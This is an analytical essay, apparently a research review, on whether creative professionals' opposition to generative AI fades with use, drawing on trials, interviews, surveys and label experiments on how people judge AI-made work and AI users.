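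Their opinions of AI in general did not all change in the same way. One cinematographer who had thought of generative tools as "unfaithful to my profession" now called this one a helper. Another became more comfortable with reshooting and "more cautious about AI generated shots" within the same hour, because the app had shown him where the model would have to guess. Nobody was willing to let the model handle the performer during the trial. Similarly, one of the Chinese painters used AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face.

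A workshop in Mali produced an even more uniform result from much weaker evidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Musical Heritage and the Construction of Peace Narratives* (Coulibaly, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes three days in which 30 people made songs about reconciliation with the music generator Suno and two chatbots. Only 13 of the participants answered the questionnaire at the end, and all 13 said their perception of generative AI in music had improved. Only five of the 30 were music students. The others came from ministries, the national youth council and women's organisations.

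Coulibaly and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limitations. The people who stayed to answer may have been the most enthusiastic, they answered straight after the workshop, and participants from public institutions may have said what the organisers hoped to hear. Participants might also have enjoyed working together on songs about peace whatever software they used. Even so, they worried about where the training data came from and how the holders of traditional music would be paid, and the workshop could not have settled either question.

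### Opinion of one tool and opinion of generative AI

In *Protosampling* (Guo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the software company Autodesk, five creative professionals spent four hours with Atelier, a digital canvas for generating pictures and video. They worked in fields such as film, animation and stage design, and all had used generative AI before. At the end they rated the same 20 statements twice, once for Atelier and once for the AI tools they already used. Their ratings show how much opinions of one AI tool can differ from opinions of others.

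All five participants agreed that Atelier, the researchers' prototype, gave them something they could freely reshape, while four disagreed that their usual tools did. All five felt a sense of agency with Atelier, but only one did with the usual tools. A cinematographer said that using Midjourney meant asking the AI for a picture, whereas Atelier felt like a workspace of their own. The ratings are probably biased toward Atelier, because the researchers recruited through their contacts, gave each person a $400 gift card and collected both sets of ratings after four hours with the prototype. Even so, the ratings show that the same person can have quite different opinions of two tools built on similar models.

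This matters for reading the other trials, because what the participants were judging was often narrower than "AI":

| Trial | Opinion asked before use? | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Rajabli and colleagues | Concern about AI in art only | AI as a supporting tool in art |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, on a different scale | Text chatbots |
| Eisenmann and colleagues | No | AI in general or the generator, as they chose |
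| *Hybrid Cinematography* | Yes | Comfort with one use of AI |
| Coulibaly and colleagues | No | Generative AI in music |
| Guo and colleagues | In an interview, without ratings | Atelier and their usual AI tools |

In these studies, researchers never had participants rate, before and after using the tool, how AI affects the profession or whether companies should be allowed to train models on artists' work. Participants gave these opinions only when they could write or talk freely, as in the Artly comments. Such opinions can also come up in interviews about a single tool. In *Composers' Evaluations of an AI Music Tool* (Row and Fazekas, 2024), professional composers who were asked about a model that writes variations raised concerns about trust, transparency and ethical design.

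If Marta, the invented illustrator who uses an image generator for sketches, tried Artly and was delighted with its advice on anatomy, she might well tell a researcher that her attitude to AI had changed. But her publishers would still be making their cheaper covers in-house. A study of writers found something similar. Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova (2025), in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, surveyed 301 freelance professional writers who regularly use AI and gave 36 an interactive task. Worry about job security was widespread among them, regardless of how much they had adopted the tools.

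*A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (2026) reports a trial of Doki, a tool for making videos by writing text. Participants who had already used AI video tools appreciated it more than newcomers did, perhaps because they had learned what to expect or because they had liked such tools from the start. One participant found the results "far from enough" for animators, whose industry has much higher standards.

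### Random assignment

No known trial has randomly assigned working creative professionals to use generative AI or work without it and measured their attitudes before and after. Some studies randomise other things. Eisenmann and his colleagues randomised the order of the pictures within each task. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), 201 American adults who use AI at least twice a week, and who were not selected as professionals, described one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, in random order. The researchers report that using AI reduced people's feeling of authenticity and their love for what they made. However, the participants had chosen which projects to use AI on, and they may have used it on those they cared less about.

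That study also gives an idea of how many people a good trial needs, which is far more than the seven in the filmmakers' trial. With 147 people, each answering about both kinds of work, a trial would have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average). If separate groups used AI and did without it, the same chance would take about 580 people, or somewhat fewer if the researchers also asked for opinions beforehand.

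Finding 580 professionals would be difficult, and the most determined opponents of AI would refuse to be assigned to use it. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 85% of the visual artists never used AI in their work. A trial limited to people who would accept assignment to either group would exclude many of the people whose resistance it was meant to explain.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by randomly offering the tool and leaving people free to decline it. Suppose they offer free subscriptions and training to half of a large group of illustrators, and 40% of that half become regular users, compared with 10% of the other half, who take up AI on their own. The offer has raised use by 30 percentage points. If everyone who got the offer, including those who declined, later rates AI 0.3 points higher on average, and the offer had no other effect on opinion, then using AI raised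 the ratings of those who took it up because of the offer by about one point (0.3 divided by 0.3). An average difference of 0.3 points is hard to detect. If individual ratings typically lie two points from the average, the trial would need more than 2,000 illustrators, and it still wouldn't show how using AI would affect those who refuse it even when it is free.

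## Interviews with people who use the tools and still object

In interviews, people who work with generative AI give several reasons for still objecting to it. Some object to things that using the tool doesn't change, such as where the training data came from. Some use it only because an employer or the market leaves them little choice, and some find that the time they save benefits a client or an employer. Others have learned the tool's faults by working with it, or have seen it take over the part of the job that made them feel like a writer or a painter.

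### Satisfied and worried at once

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published interviews with 125 creative workers. Nearly half were writers, a fifth were visual artists, and the rest included filmmakers, designers, musicians and craft workers. Each had a written interview of 10 to 15 minutes with a program running on Claude, Anthropic's own model, and filled in a survey. Of the 125, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work, so at least 29% reported saving time but not doing better work. One web content writer reported going from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000.

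In the interviews, 70% mentioned trying to manage how other people judge their use of AI. The figure was 69% among 1,000 people from all kinds of occupations, so this unease isn't specific to the arts. Anthropic reports that anxiety about income appeared throughout the interviews, but gives no percentage. A voice actor said that some kinds of voice work, such as industrial recordings, had "essentially died". Software that rated the emotions in the transcripts scored game developers and visual artists high on both satisfaction and worry, and rated designers as mostly frustrated. Satisfaction and worry are compatible if the satisfaction is with the tool and the worry is about the trade, though Anthropic calls the combination paradoxical.

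These interviews can't show how many creative workers object to AI. Nearly all the participants used it, since 97% said it saved them time. Anthropic recruited them through websites where people do small online jobs for pay, and warns that this may have favoured people with good or long experience of AI. Participants also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI, which may have put off the most hostile people and made the rest politer. Anthropic sells AI tools, though not ones that make pictures, video or music. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the 97% figure, but it makes the reports of worry more believable. Anthropic's goals for the interviews covered how people use AI, how it affects their work and what they expect of the future, but not how companies train the models. The absence of objections to training from the published findings is therefore weak evidence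 that participants had none.

### Worry that faded with use

The best interview evidence that using the tools softens opinion of them comes from *Will potential threats persist?* (Jia, Zhao and Zhang, 2025). In April 2024, Jia, Zhao and Zhang interviewed 18 creative professionals for about an hour each, including designers, programmers, a game music producer and an advertising planner. They recruited them through personal contacts and online communities such as the Chinese social network Weibo.

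Jia and colleagues describe three stages in people's responses to generative AI. On first contact, people felt threatened, and some avoided the tools, spoke out against them or changed jobs. One participant had quit programming, believing AI would eventually take the job. Once people adopted the tools, they found them useful and noticed that the tools still needed a person, so the worry came and went. One called AI an "invisible assistant" and had almost forgotten the earlier stress. Those who had fully adapted felt in control, and one now saw other people, not AI, as the competition.

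The interviewees named several benefits of the tools, such as speed, independence and staying competitive. Their accounts fit the technology acceptance model, in which people's opinion of a tool depends on how useful they find it, better than the exposure effect that Jia and colleagues see in them. The exposure effect requires only familiarity with a tool, not any benefit from it.

They gave only one interview each, however, so the stages rest on memory and on comparing people with different amounts of experience. A selection effect may therefore explain some of the calm among experienced users. People who understood AI well and were open to new things felt less stress, and they may have been like that before they used it. (The paper's numbers don't quite fit together either. It quotes a nineteenth participant, and its split of 53% men and 47% women is possible for 17 or 19 people but not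 for 18.)

The fear of losing out to AI faded in these accounts, but Jia and colleagues don't report whether anyone had come to accept how companies train the models. Long use also brought a new worry about dependence. One participant put their efficiency at 100% before ChatGPT and up to 200% with it, but thought it might drop to 50% if they lost the tool.

### Objections that practice leaves untouched

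People's opinions of a tool can change considerably while they still object to its training data. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Confrontation or Acceptance*, interviewed 20 first-year students at a Chinese art college. Many were hostile to AI at first and warmed to it as they used it, but all 20 believed that companies had trained the models on artists' work without permission.

But this came to matter less to many of them. Many tolerated the tools even though they thought the copyright problem was hard to solve. Some had softened without using AI more deeply, and Zhang and Li suggest this was because they had seen how much the public liked it and how little artists' resistance achieved. In a survey, such resignation would appear as an improved attitude.

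Knowing how the generators work might weaken the objection in some cases. Eight of the students thought an image generator copies patches of existing pictures and pastes them together, and these eight were strongly against AI art. Generators normally build a new picture from random noise, although they can sometimes closely reproduce an existing one. But an artist can use a generator for years without learning this, and the other twelve students, who had a better idea of how the models learn, also believed the training was unauthorised.

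In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers about consent, credit and payment. All 20 wanted to be paid if a company trained a model on their work, though many employees thought their salary covered this while they worked there. Almost all wanted the company to ask them first. They disagreed about credit. Some thought they were too little known for it to matter, and others didn't want their names on a model that strangers could use to make, for example, far-right pictures. Several objected much more to training on their personal projects than on work they had made for an employer.

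Asking people for consent to train AI on their work may achieve less than it seems to. One software engineer pointed out that staff can't really refuse when the company owns their work. Another was fairly comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but would be far more reluctant once they could threaten his job. A freelance writer also didn't mind training, but worried about AI eventually writing a convincing novel. The last two are concerned partly about competition, so their objections to training should grow as the tools improve. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that models reach expert-level writing after additional training on high-quality books, which brings a convincing AI novel closer.

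Better terms could therefore soften opinion where hands-on use doesn't. Artists and designers told Kyi and colleagues that they preferred tools trained on licensed or public-domain pictures, such as Adobe Firefly. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), beginners tied their willingness to use AI features to permission, payment and visible information about where the data came from. But better terms wouldn't satisfy everyone. An illustrator interviewed by Jiang and colleagues reported dropping Adobe's programs entirely for fear that the company would train on a client's work. The artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* see art as something a community makes together and AI as a way of exploiting workers, and licensing would not change those views.

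Some people object to the energy that AI consumes or to who owns it. In May 2026 the magazine Creative Boom asked members of its private community whether their views had changed in the past year, and *Have your views on AI changed?* (2026) quotes eleven of them. Todd Walker's views had not changed, and he cited stolen art, ecological damage, lost livelihoods and the people who profit. Edmund Keefe, who lectures in product design engineering, thinks AI systems are very good for administration and uses some of them daily. His only concern is that a small number of people own them, which better results or more practice won't address. Like the game developers' written comments, these answers show that some people use AI and still object to it, but not how common this is.

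The published results on the Chinese painters leave open whether daily users would drop the objection over the years even if companies went on collecting data as before. If they did, the objection would be less durable than described here.

### Use without a choice

People who dislike a tool usually stop using it if they can. Those who must keep using it still dislike it, which distinguishes reluctant adoption from ordinary use. A manager in the study by Jia and colleagues had ordered staff to use AI in their creative work. A media and marketing worker told Jiang and colleagues that a former boss had said employees who wanted a future in the company must embrace AI. Every department that tried it had reported that it did some things much worse.

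The market can have the same effect on freelancers, who have no boss to give such orders. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reports a survey of freelancers' clients in which 81% encouraged some use of AI and 39% wanted as much of it as possible. The percentages imply only 64 clients, and the study concerns freelance work in general. The participants in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) felt they had to adapt or become obsolete. An artist told Anthropic they feared they might have to sell generated content to make a living.

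A 1959 experiment by the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith suggests why pressure to use a tool might preserve an objection to it. They had students do a boring task and then paid them to tell the next person that it was fun. Students who got one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who got twenty. The usual explanation is that twenty dollars was enough to justify the lie, while students who got one dollar had no good excuse and so adjusted their opinion. By analogy, an illustrator who freely takes up a tool she thinks unethical has a reason to decide that it isn't so bad, while one whose boss insists on it can blame the boss and keep her objection.

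*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) gives pressure a larger role. It argues that artists must use AI to survive in companies but avoid it to keep their credibility, and that this bind, along with unemployment and false accusations, has led them to reject the technology outright. Its evidence of rejection is the survey of visual artists by Jiang and colleagues. But only about a third of those artists said that bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI. Another third said they were discouraged from using it, and the rest reported neither. Since nearly everyone in all three groups disliked AI, pressure to use it can't be the main source of the dislike and at most stops it from fading.

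Being required to use AI doesn't always make people resent it. One woman told Jia and colleagues that she had been reluctant to learn Midjourney on her own until her company trained the whole staff, and she described the training as helpful. In a study of Chinese painters, the professionals were under more pressure than the hobbyists but had a better opinion of AI. A fair test would compare people whose managers require AI with people who chose to use it and do the same job in similar firms. If the two groups think equally well of it, compulsion matters less than the interviews suggest.

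### Who benefits from the time saved

If the web content writer who went from 2,000 words a day to 5,000 is paid by the word and the rate stays the same, the writer's daily income rises to two and a half times what it was. If the client learns how quickly the work now goes and cuts the rate by 60%, the writer earns the same for 5,000 words as before for 2,000. Any deeper cut leaves the writer worse off, even though the tool works perfectly.

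For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh in mid-2025. Most were students who did design, software, marketing or writing for clients on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Of the 21 who used generative AI in their work, 13 saw it replacing freelance work or expected it to, compared with 3 of the 9 who did not use it. The numbers are too small to prove much, but there is no sign in them that using the tools had reassured anyone.

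The freelancers described how their prices fall. A woman who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing said that clients offer less than she quotes and, when she asks why, tell her "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can make this argument even if they don't use AI or know how to. Another freelancer recalled an unwritten rule in his community that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but people now do it for one, two or three. Clients also make a first draft themselves and pay a freelancer only for the remaining work, which is smaller and harder.

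Hasan calls this the adoption bind. Each freelancer is better off using AI because it is faster, whatever the others do. But when competitors and clients have it too, the task looks easy and the price drops for everyone. He presents this as a proposition to test. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and the man with the five-dollar rule blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites such as Canva, then AI. Nobody said that using AI had lowered their own prices.

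Eleven of the 16 freelancers who saw AI replacing people thought it would replace somebody else, such as beginners, people who do only simple tasks, or people in another trade. A web developer thought the effect on graphic design and content writing was very bad but saw high demand for his own work. Someone who believes this can use AI contentedly and still expect it to destroy jobs, at least until it reaches their own tasks.

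Elsewhere, too, the savings often go to the person who used to hire someone. A creative director told Anthropic about no longer hiring a product photographer who had charged $2,000 a day. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 54% of the visual artists said AI had lowered their income, and a third said people now expected their work sooner. The Chinese concept artist who tripled her output for almost the same money had the same experience.

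Users who benefit from the time they save tend to sound happier. A photographer in the Anthropic interviews cut delivery from 12 weeks to about three and used the spare time for edits that previously went undone. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), a survey of creative professionals, 66% reported earning more with AI and 80% thought it would enhance creativity, though half also expected it to replace some creative tasks.

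But pay can't explain all of the difference in opinion. Most advanced users in the survey of writers thought AI was good for the profession, but only a quarter of those who freelance or work in small agencies said it had raised their income. Many writers therefore approve of AI without earning more from it. The pay explanation would be much weaker if users whose pay had risen were just as pessimistic about their trade as users whose pay had fallen.

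### Faults that appear with practice

Sandrine Bascouert, a photo retoucher, tried the generative AI models Gemini 3 and Flux Kontext in Photoshop on portraits for a major brand. She told Creative Boom that she used 4,000 credits, the units that pay for each attempt, on ten images. She still did most of the work by hand, and the usable parts of the AI output needed heavy retouching. She concluded that generative AI wasn't ready for critical work. She isn't hostile to automation, since she called older Photoshop features such as content-aware fill fantastic.

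Creative director Paul Leon's studio tested generative AI and decided firmly against it. Creative Boom doesn't report the studio's reasons, so poor results may not have been the main reason. Leon doesn't object to machine learning that cuts a figure out of a photograph or helps diagnose cancer. Most surveys would probably count him as a non-user.

Other complaints are about control. Amy Lay, a branding designer, compared AI to a trainee who doesn't really listen and goes off to do something else. The freelancers in *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) found that AI often lacked the context of a project and gave misleading results that wasted their time. People discover these faults mainly on real jobs, where a client wants one particular thing, rather than in half an hour of play.

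The art students Zhang and Li interviewed thought better of AI when they first tried the tools, because the speed astonished all of them. Their opinion fell when they found that they couldn't get the tools to draw what they had in mind or change one part of a finished picture. It rose again among those who kept going and mastered the tools, for example in an internship. A short trial would therefore measure many people's attitudes near their first peak. The later rise is harder to interpret, because students who persisted may have liked AI better to begin with. The paper draws these changes as a curve, which is based on what students said and not on measurements.

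Some of the people Jia and colleagues interviewed became less tense about AI after noticing that ChatGPT reached wrong conclusions by plausible reasoning, and three relieved their stress by swapping stories of its failures online. Using the tool had lowered their opinion of its output and made them more hopeful about their own jobs, so a better model would make them less hopeful.

A model's faults are less reassuring to an illustrator when clients can't see them. Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024), in *Copying style, Extracting value*, gave each of four illustrators an image model tuned to that illustrator's own style. The illustrators thought that the model reproduced fragments of their style but missed the quality that emerges from the whole. They also thought that it copied the other illustrators' work more successfully than their own. Each apparently noticed what was missing only in the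 style they knew well. Clients lack that familiarity, and Porquet and colleagues conclude that such copies can fail in the artist's eyes and still be poised to replace the artist's work. Hands-on use may therefore deepen opposition by showing illustrators that they could lose jobs to something they consider worse.

Objections based on poor results should fade sooner than any others. The Chinese painters' opinion of AI rose steeply while the pictures were getting better. If retouchers still refused a model that could finish Bascouert's portraits in two attempts, poor results would not have been their real reason for objecting.

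### When the tool does the part that mattered

All 125 creative workers told Anthropic that they wanted to remain in control of what they made, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. These people were uneasy about handing over the decisions that made the work theirs, and did not complain about speed or quality.

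The art students saw a use for AI in jobs, but most saw none in the art they made for themselves. One compared the urge to draw to hunger, which you can't satisfy by having someone else eat. Jonathan Wilcock, a copywriter who responded to Creative Boom, had become even more opposed to using AI for his thinking, writing or editing.

This happens outside the arts too. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that programmers felt increasingly cut off from their work as AI took over writing the code. Some questioned not only the value of their skills but also whether the work was still authentically theirs. Testers, who had not written the product themselves, felt instead that their standing was open to negotiation. Few programmers think of themselves as artists, so a romantic idea of art can't fully explain these reactions. The discomfort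 seems to start when a tool does what a person spent years learning to do.

Opinion should therefore depend on which part of the job people hand over. Gavin Brophy, a brand designer who spoke to Creative Boom, is content to use AI daily for the mundane work he isn't good at. Half of the artists who tried Artly, which leaves the drawing to them, said they had reconsidered their view of AI. Meng and colleagues found that copyright, authorship and creative labour kept coming up as limits on what the Chinese painters would delegate. People's sense of their professional identity can also change. Several told Jia and colleagues that they had gone from coder to manager of the technology, or from photographer to verifier of pictures, and described this as adapting, though some may simply have accepted a change they didn't want.

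Studies disagree on whether people with long careers, who have the most invested in their professional identity, resist AI the most. Tsao and colleagues found that across the creative fields senior practitioners were deeply sceptical and beginners more enthusiastic. But in the game industry survey by Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka, the least experienced professionals were the most negative. Beginners have another reason to worry, because they depend on simple jobs that AI can do. A designer in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* warned that AI could take away novices' chance to start at all.

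The explanation would be wrong if the same artists objected just as strongly to AI that answers their emails as to AI that draws their characters. Jiang and colleagues found that the visual artists they studied mostly avoided both text and image models, which counts somewhat against the explanation. A few distinguished between the two and used ChatGPT for marketing keywords or to transcribe meetings.

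### Is resistance strongest where the work is physical?

Tsao and colleagues, at two universities in Hong Kong, look more broadly at why some fields resist generative AI more than others. They narrowed 2,393 search results to 57 papers published between January 2022 and March 2025, and graded how far the technology had entered each kind of creative work. They argue that resistance is strongest where people value embodied practice, meaning hands-on knowledge that depends on trained senses and movement and is hard to put into words. It should be weakest where the knowledge is easy to write down and the result is digital.

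| Field | High uptake | Moderate uptake | Low uptake or resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual art and design | Digital art, graphic design, concept art | Fashion and industrial design, non-digital art | Traditional fine art, specialised crafts |
| Writing | Content marketing, editorial support | Technical writing, genre fiction, experimental poetry | Literary fiction, personal essays, traditional poetry |
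| Performing arts | Electronic music, experimental dance, audio engineering | Contemporary music and dance, voice work | Classical music, traditional dance, dramatic theatre |

Architecture and urban planning, which the review treats separately, come out as moderate to high.

The art students interviewed by Zhang and Li also saw no need for AI in sculpture, easel painting or dyeing and weaving, which fits the claim, while they saw uses for it at every stage of information design. But people can see no need for AI without objecting to it, as a weaver may ignore an image generator simply because it can't weave.

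The claim that resistance depends on how physical the work is fits dance, fiction and architecture badly. Experimental and traditional dancers both work with their bodies, yet they are at opposite ends of the scale of resistance. A literary novelist and a crime writer both type words into a file, so the claim doesn't explain why the novelist would resist more. Buildings are about as physical and permanent as anything people make, yet architects adopt AI quite readily.

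These cases fit better with another idea from Tsao and colleagues, that uptake depends on what a field values. Experimental choreographers look for surprise and treat a computer's glitches as material, while traditional dancers want to preserve a form. Genre novelists write for a market that rewards speed, and essayists sell a personal voice. Embodiment often accompanies a concern for tradition or authenticity, which may be why it looked like the cause.

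The grades also have weaknesses. Tsao and colleagues assigned them by judgement from studies that were mostly small, short and in English, without weighting them by quality. The grades measure uptake, which can be high even where there is a lot of resistance. Concept art and digital art are both listed under high uptake, yet nearly all the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues, some of them concept artists, dislike generative AI.

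Tsao and colleagues also wonder whether talk of embodiment and authenticity is partly a way for professionals to protect their market. If so, the loudest objections should come from fields where AI competes best, not from sculpture or classical music. The survey of visual artists points that way, since 80% believe they are competing with AI. But self-interest doesn't make an objection false, and an illustrator who fears for her income may also be right that a company used her pictures without asking.

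## How peers, clients and audiences judge the use of AI

An illustrator deciding whether to use AI also has to consider how other people will react. Colleagues may avoid her, buyers may pay less for her pictures, and a prize jury may reject her work. Contrary to what many people expect, this disapproval may not fade as society gets used to the tools. Even if it does, the opposition of creative professionals may not fade with it, because their own objections may not depend on what other people think.

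Acceptance of AI could spread through colleagues, clients or institutions. When respected colleagues show their AI work openly, newcomers learn that using the tools won't ruin their reputations. The Chinese painters had a similar experience when AI drafts began to fill their group chats. Clients can come to expect the speed that AI allows, and artists who work without it then have to justify themselves. Unions, publishers and prize juries can write rules on which uses they permit and which need a credit, so that artists who follow the rules don't have to hide their use of AI.

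Colleagues can also prolong resistance by mocking AI users, clients by insisting on human work, and institutions by banning the tools. Some artists will then refuse to use AI, and others will use it quietly, which does little for acceptance because nobody sees it.

If a company trained its AI on an artist's pictures without asking, her objection to that still holds when all her friends use the product. But social acceptance may soften her attitude, as Zhang and Li suspected of some of their art students.

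### The same picture with two labels

Psychologists show people the same pictures with different labels, so that differences in quality can't explain lower ratings for those labelled as AI. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments on this bias with 2,965 people, run when image generators were still new to most of the public.

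In the first experiment, 119 people each rated 28 pictures. For each person, the researchers randomly labelled half of the pictures "human-made" and half "AI-made", so the same picture had different labels for different people. The AI label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points. The drop was small but consistent, equal to 0.51 standard deviations of the differences between each person's average ratings under the two labels. If those differences follow a bell curve, about seven in ten participants rated the "AI" pictures lower. Yet more than 70% said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

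| What people rated | Size of the penalty for an AI label (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| How expensive the picture looks | 0.57 |
| Skill | 0.48 |
| Complexity | 0.36 |
| Colourfulness | 0.30 |
| Emotion | 0.27 |
| Liking | 0.25 |
| Inspiration | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 0.21 |

The label had the least effect on judgements of brightness, which anyone can see. It lowered judgements of price and skill the most. Professionals depend on these judgements, and viewers have to base them on what they believe about the maker.

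In the second experiment, 415 people saw the same pictures, but in separate groups so that nobody compared the two labels. One group saw only AI labels, another saw no labels, and a third was told that some of the pictures were AI-made but not which ones. The AI label again lowered ratings of price and skill compared with no label. Most other differences, such as those in colour and complexity, were no longer significant. Horton and colleagues think the first experiment had exaggerated them by having people compare labels back to back. The second experiment is closer to the experience of coming across a single AI illustration in a magazine. Of the people who saw only AI labels, 87% still considered the vast majority of the pictures to be art, so the public may be more willing to call AI pictures art than to pay for them.

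The third and fourth experiments may help explain why resistance could last. In the third, 405 people judged two paintings that a private gallery was supposedly selling. They rated the second painting, labelled human-made, higher if the first had been labelled AI-made than if it had also been labelled human-made. The fourth experiment, with 789 people, found the same effect on ratings of creativity. Horton and colleagues had preregistered it, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The gain for the human-labelled painting appeared slightly larger among participants with more artistic experience, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

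These results suggest that artists can profit from refusing to use AI and advertising that they don't use it. If buyers behave like these participants, work they believe is human-made will gain value as AI pictures fill the market. The spread of AI would then give artists a stronger financial reason to resist it. But most people can't tell AI pictures from human ones, so the gain depends on buyers trusting the label. Artists who sell human-made work therefore have an interest in exposing anyone who uses AI and denies it.

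Horton and colleagues also described some pictures as the joint work of an artist and an AI program. On average, people rated these between the pictures described as human-made and those described as AI-made. An illustrator who admits to sketching with a generator can therefore expect part of the penalty for AI work. People gave the human partner more credit when they had first seen work described as made by AI alone.

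A later experiment tested whether the label changes how people look at a picture as well as how they rate it. Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, showed 92 students at the University of Notre Dame 24 biblical scenes made with the image generator DALL-E 2. They told half of the students that AI had made the pictures and the other half that the pictures came from students on a course called "Picturing the Bible". Each picture stayed on the screen for ten seconds while a camera tracked the viewer's eyes.

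Students who believed people had painted the pictures rated them 5.12 out of 7 on average, and the others rated them 4.47. The article reports an effect size of 0.22, but that must be an error, because the averages and their spread give about 0.73. Some of the gap could come from students judging fellow students' work more gently. Both groups' eyes paused about as often and for about as long, and their pupils were about the same size. In an exploratory analysis, students seemed to look longer at faces when they thought a person had painted them, but the main measures give no sign that people look less carefully at pictures they think AI made before rating them lower.

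After seeing the pictures, the students also answered general questions about AI. On a five-point scale, those who knew they were looking at AI art averaged 3.33 for positive attitudes, and those who didn't know averaged 3.32. Because Cunningham and colleagues had assigned the students at random, this is a small test of whether knowingly looking at AI art improves a person's opinion of AI. Four minutes of it made no visible difference, but with 46 students in each group, the study would probably have missed a shift smaller than about 0.3 points.

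### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The penalty was 0.51 standard deviations in Horton's first experiment and about 0.73 in the Notre Dame study, but these numbers are on different scales and don't show that the penalty grew. Horton and colleagues divided the average difference by the variation in each person's own preference for human work, whereas the 0.73 uses the variation between students. The participants and pictures also differed, and Cunningham and colleagues chose sacred subjects because they expected machines to seem especially out of place there.

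A study of the trend would have to show the same pictures, with the same labels, to similar people every year. It should also include professionals. The earlier experiments that Cunningham and colleagues review found a stronger penalty among experts, a weaker one for abstract art, and none at all in some viewing conditions. Much of the research leaves experts out. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews only the judgements of ordinary viewers, not those of artists and critics, on whom an artist's standing in the trade largely depends.

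The penalty for AI work could shrink for a few years and then stop shrinking. Viewers may rate the work lower partly because they expect it to be poor, and that expectation should weaken as they see better pictures. They may also do so because they believe that a machine has no feelings to express or that the company behind it took other people's work, and better pictures don't address either objection.

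Public opinion of AI in general got worse as image generators and chatbots first reached the wider public. Cunningham and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023.

### How colleagues judge a person who uses AI

Professionals who use AI also risk people thinking less of them, whatever those people think of the work. Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, became interested in this after employees at several organisations told her that they hesitated to use generative AI. According to PsyPost, they worried about how it would look, not about the quality of the output. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people that tested whether this worry was justified.

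Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Other people did rate employees who had used AI worse on all three. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, adds that AI users were judged more harshly than people who had asked a colleague or used other software, so the judges weren't simply penalising people for needing help.

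The hiring experiment is the most relevant to whether disapproval will fade. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster on the experiment, describes the task as incentive-compatible, meaning that participants had a real reason to choose the candidate they thought best. Participants who didn't use AI hired AI users at a lower rate. If that is typical, the penalty should shrink as more managers take up the tools. For example, if non-users were ten percentage points less likely to hire an AI user and users had no such prejudice, a fall in non-users from 80% to 40% of managers would cut the average penalty from eight points to four.

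That calculation assumes that managers lose the prejudice when they start using AI. They may not, because the people who use AI now may have been more tolerant to begin with.

Evidence from programming also suggests that the penalty can persist where AI use is heavy. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Engineers who believed a colleague had written it with AI rated that colleague's competence 9% lower on average, and the drop was larger when the colleague was a woman or an older worker.

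The penalty may be larger for artists. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises a 2025 paper by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, who found that people criticise the use of AI much more for tasks that bind people together than for practical jobs such as writing code or organising schedules. James Everett explains that using AI for the social tasks makes people think you care less about them. A portrait of somebody's late father or a song for a wedding is closer to a social task than to a practical one. Stock pictures for a company brochure are probably judged more like code.

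*Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that once AI is standard, a colleague's use of it reveals little about them, and people respond to what the colleague produces with it. An illustrator may then no longer mind that a colleague uses AI but resent that the colleague now delivers three drawings a day, since managers will notice. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) suggests that colleagues may still think less of AI users even in organisations that encourage the tools. A studio's managers can therefore accept AI long before its artists do.

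### What hidden use does to surveys and to reputations

The Duke researchers think employees who expect a penalty may hide their use of AI altogether. Seven in ten of the creative workers Anthropic interviewed mentioned managing how others judge their use of AI. Hidden use can distort survey results in either direction, depending on who hides it.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 illustrators in a trade use AI. Of these users, 24 think well of it, as do 6 of the 60 non-users, so 30% of the trade is favourable. If ten of the favourable users deny both using AI and thinking well of it, a survey would find 30 users, 47% of them favourable, instead of 40 users, 60% of them favourable. The trade as a whole would appear 20% favourable instead of 30%. If ten of the unfavourable users instead deny only their use, the survey would find 80% of users favourable, well above the true 60%, while the figure for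 the whole trade would stay at 30%.

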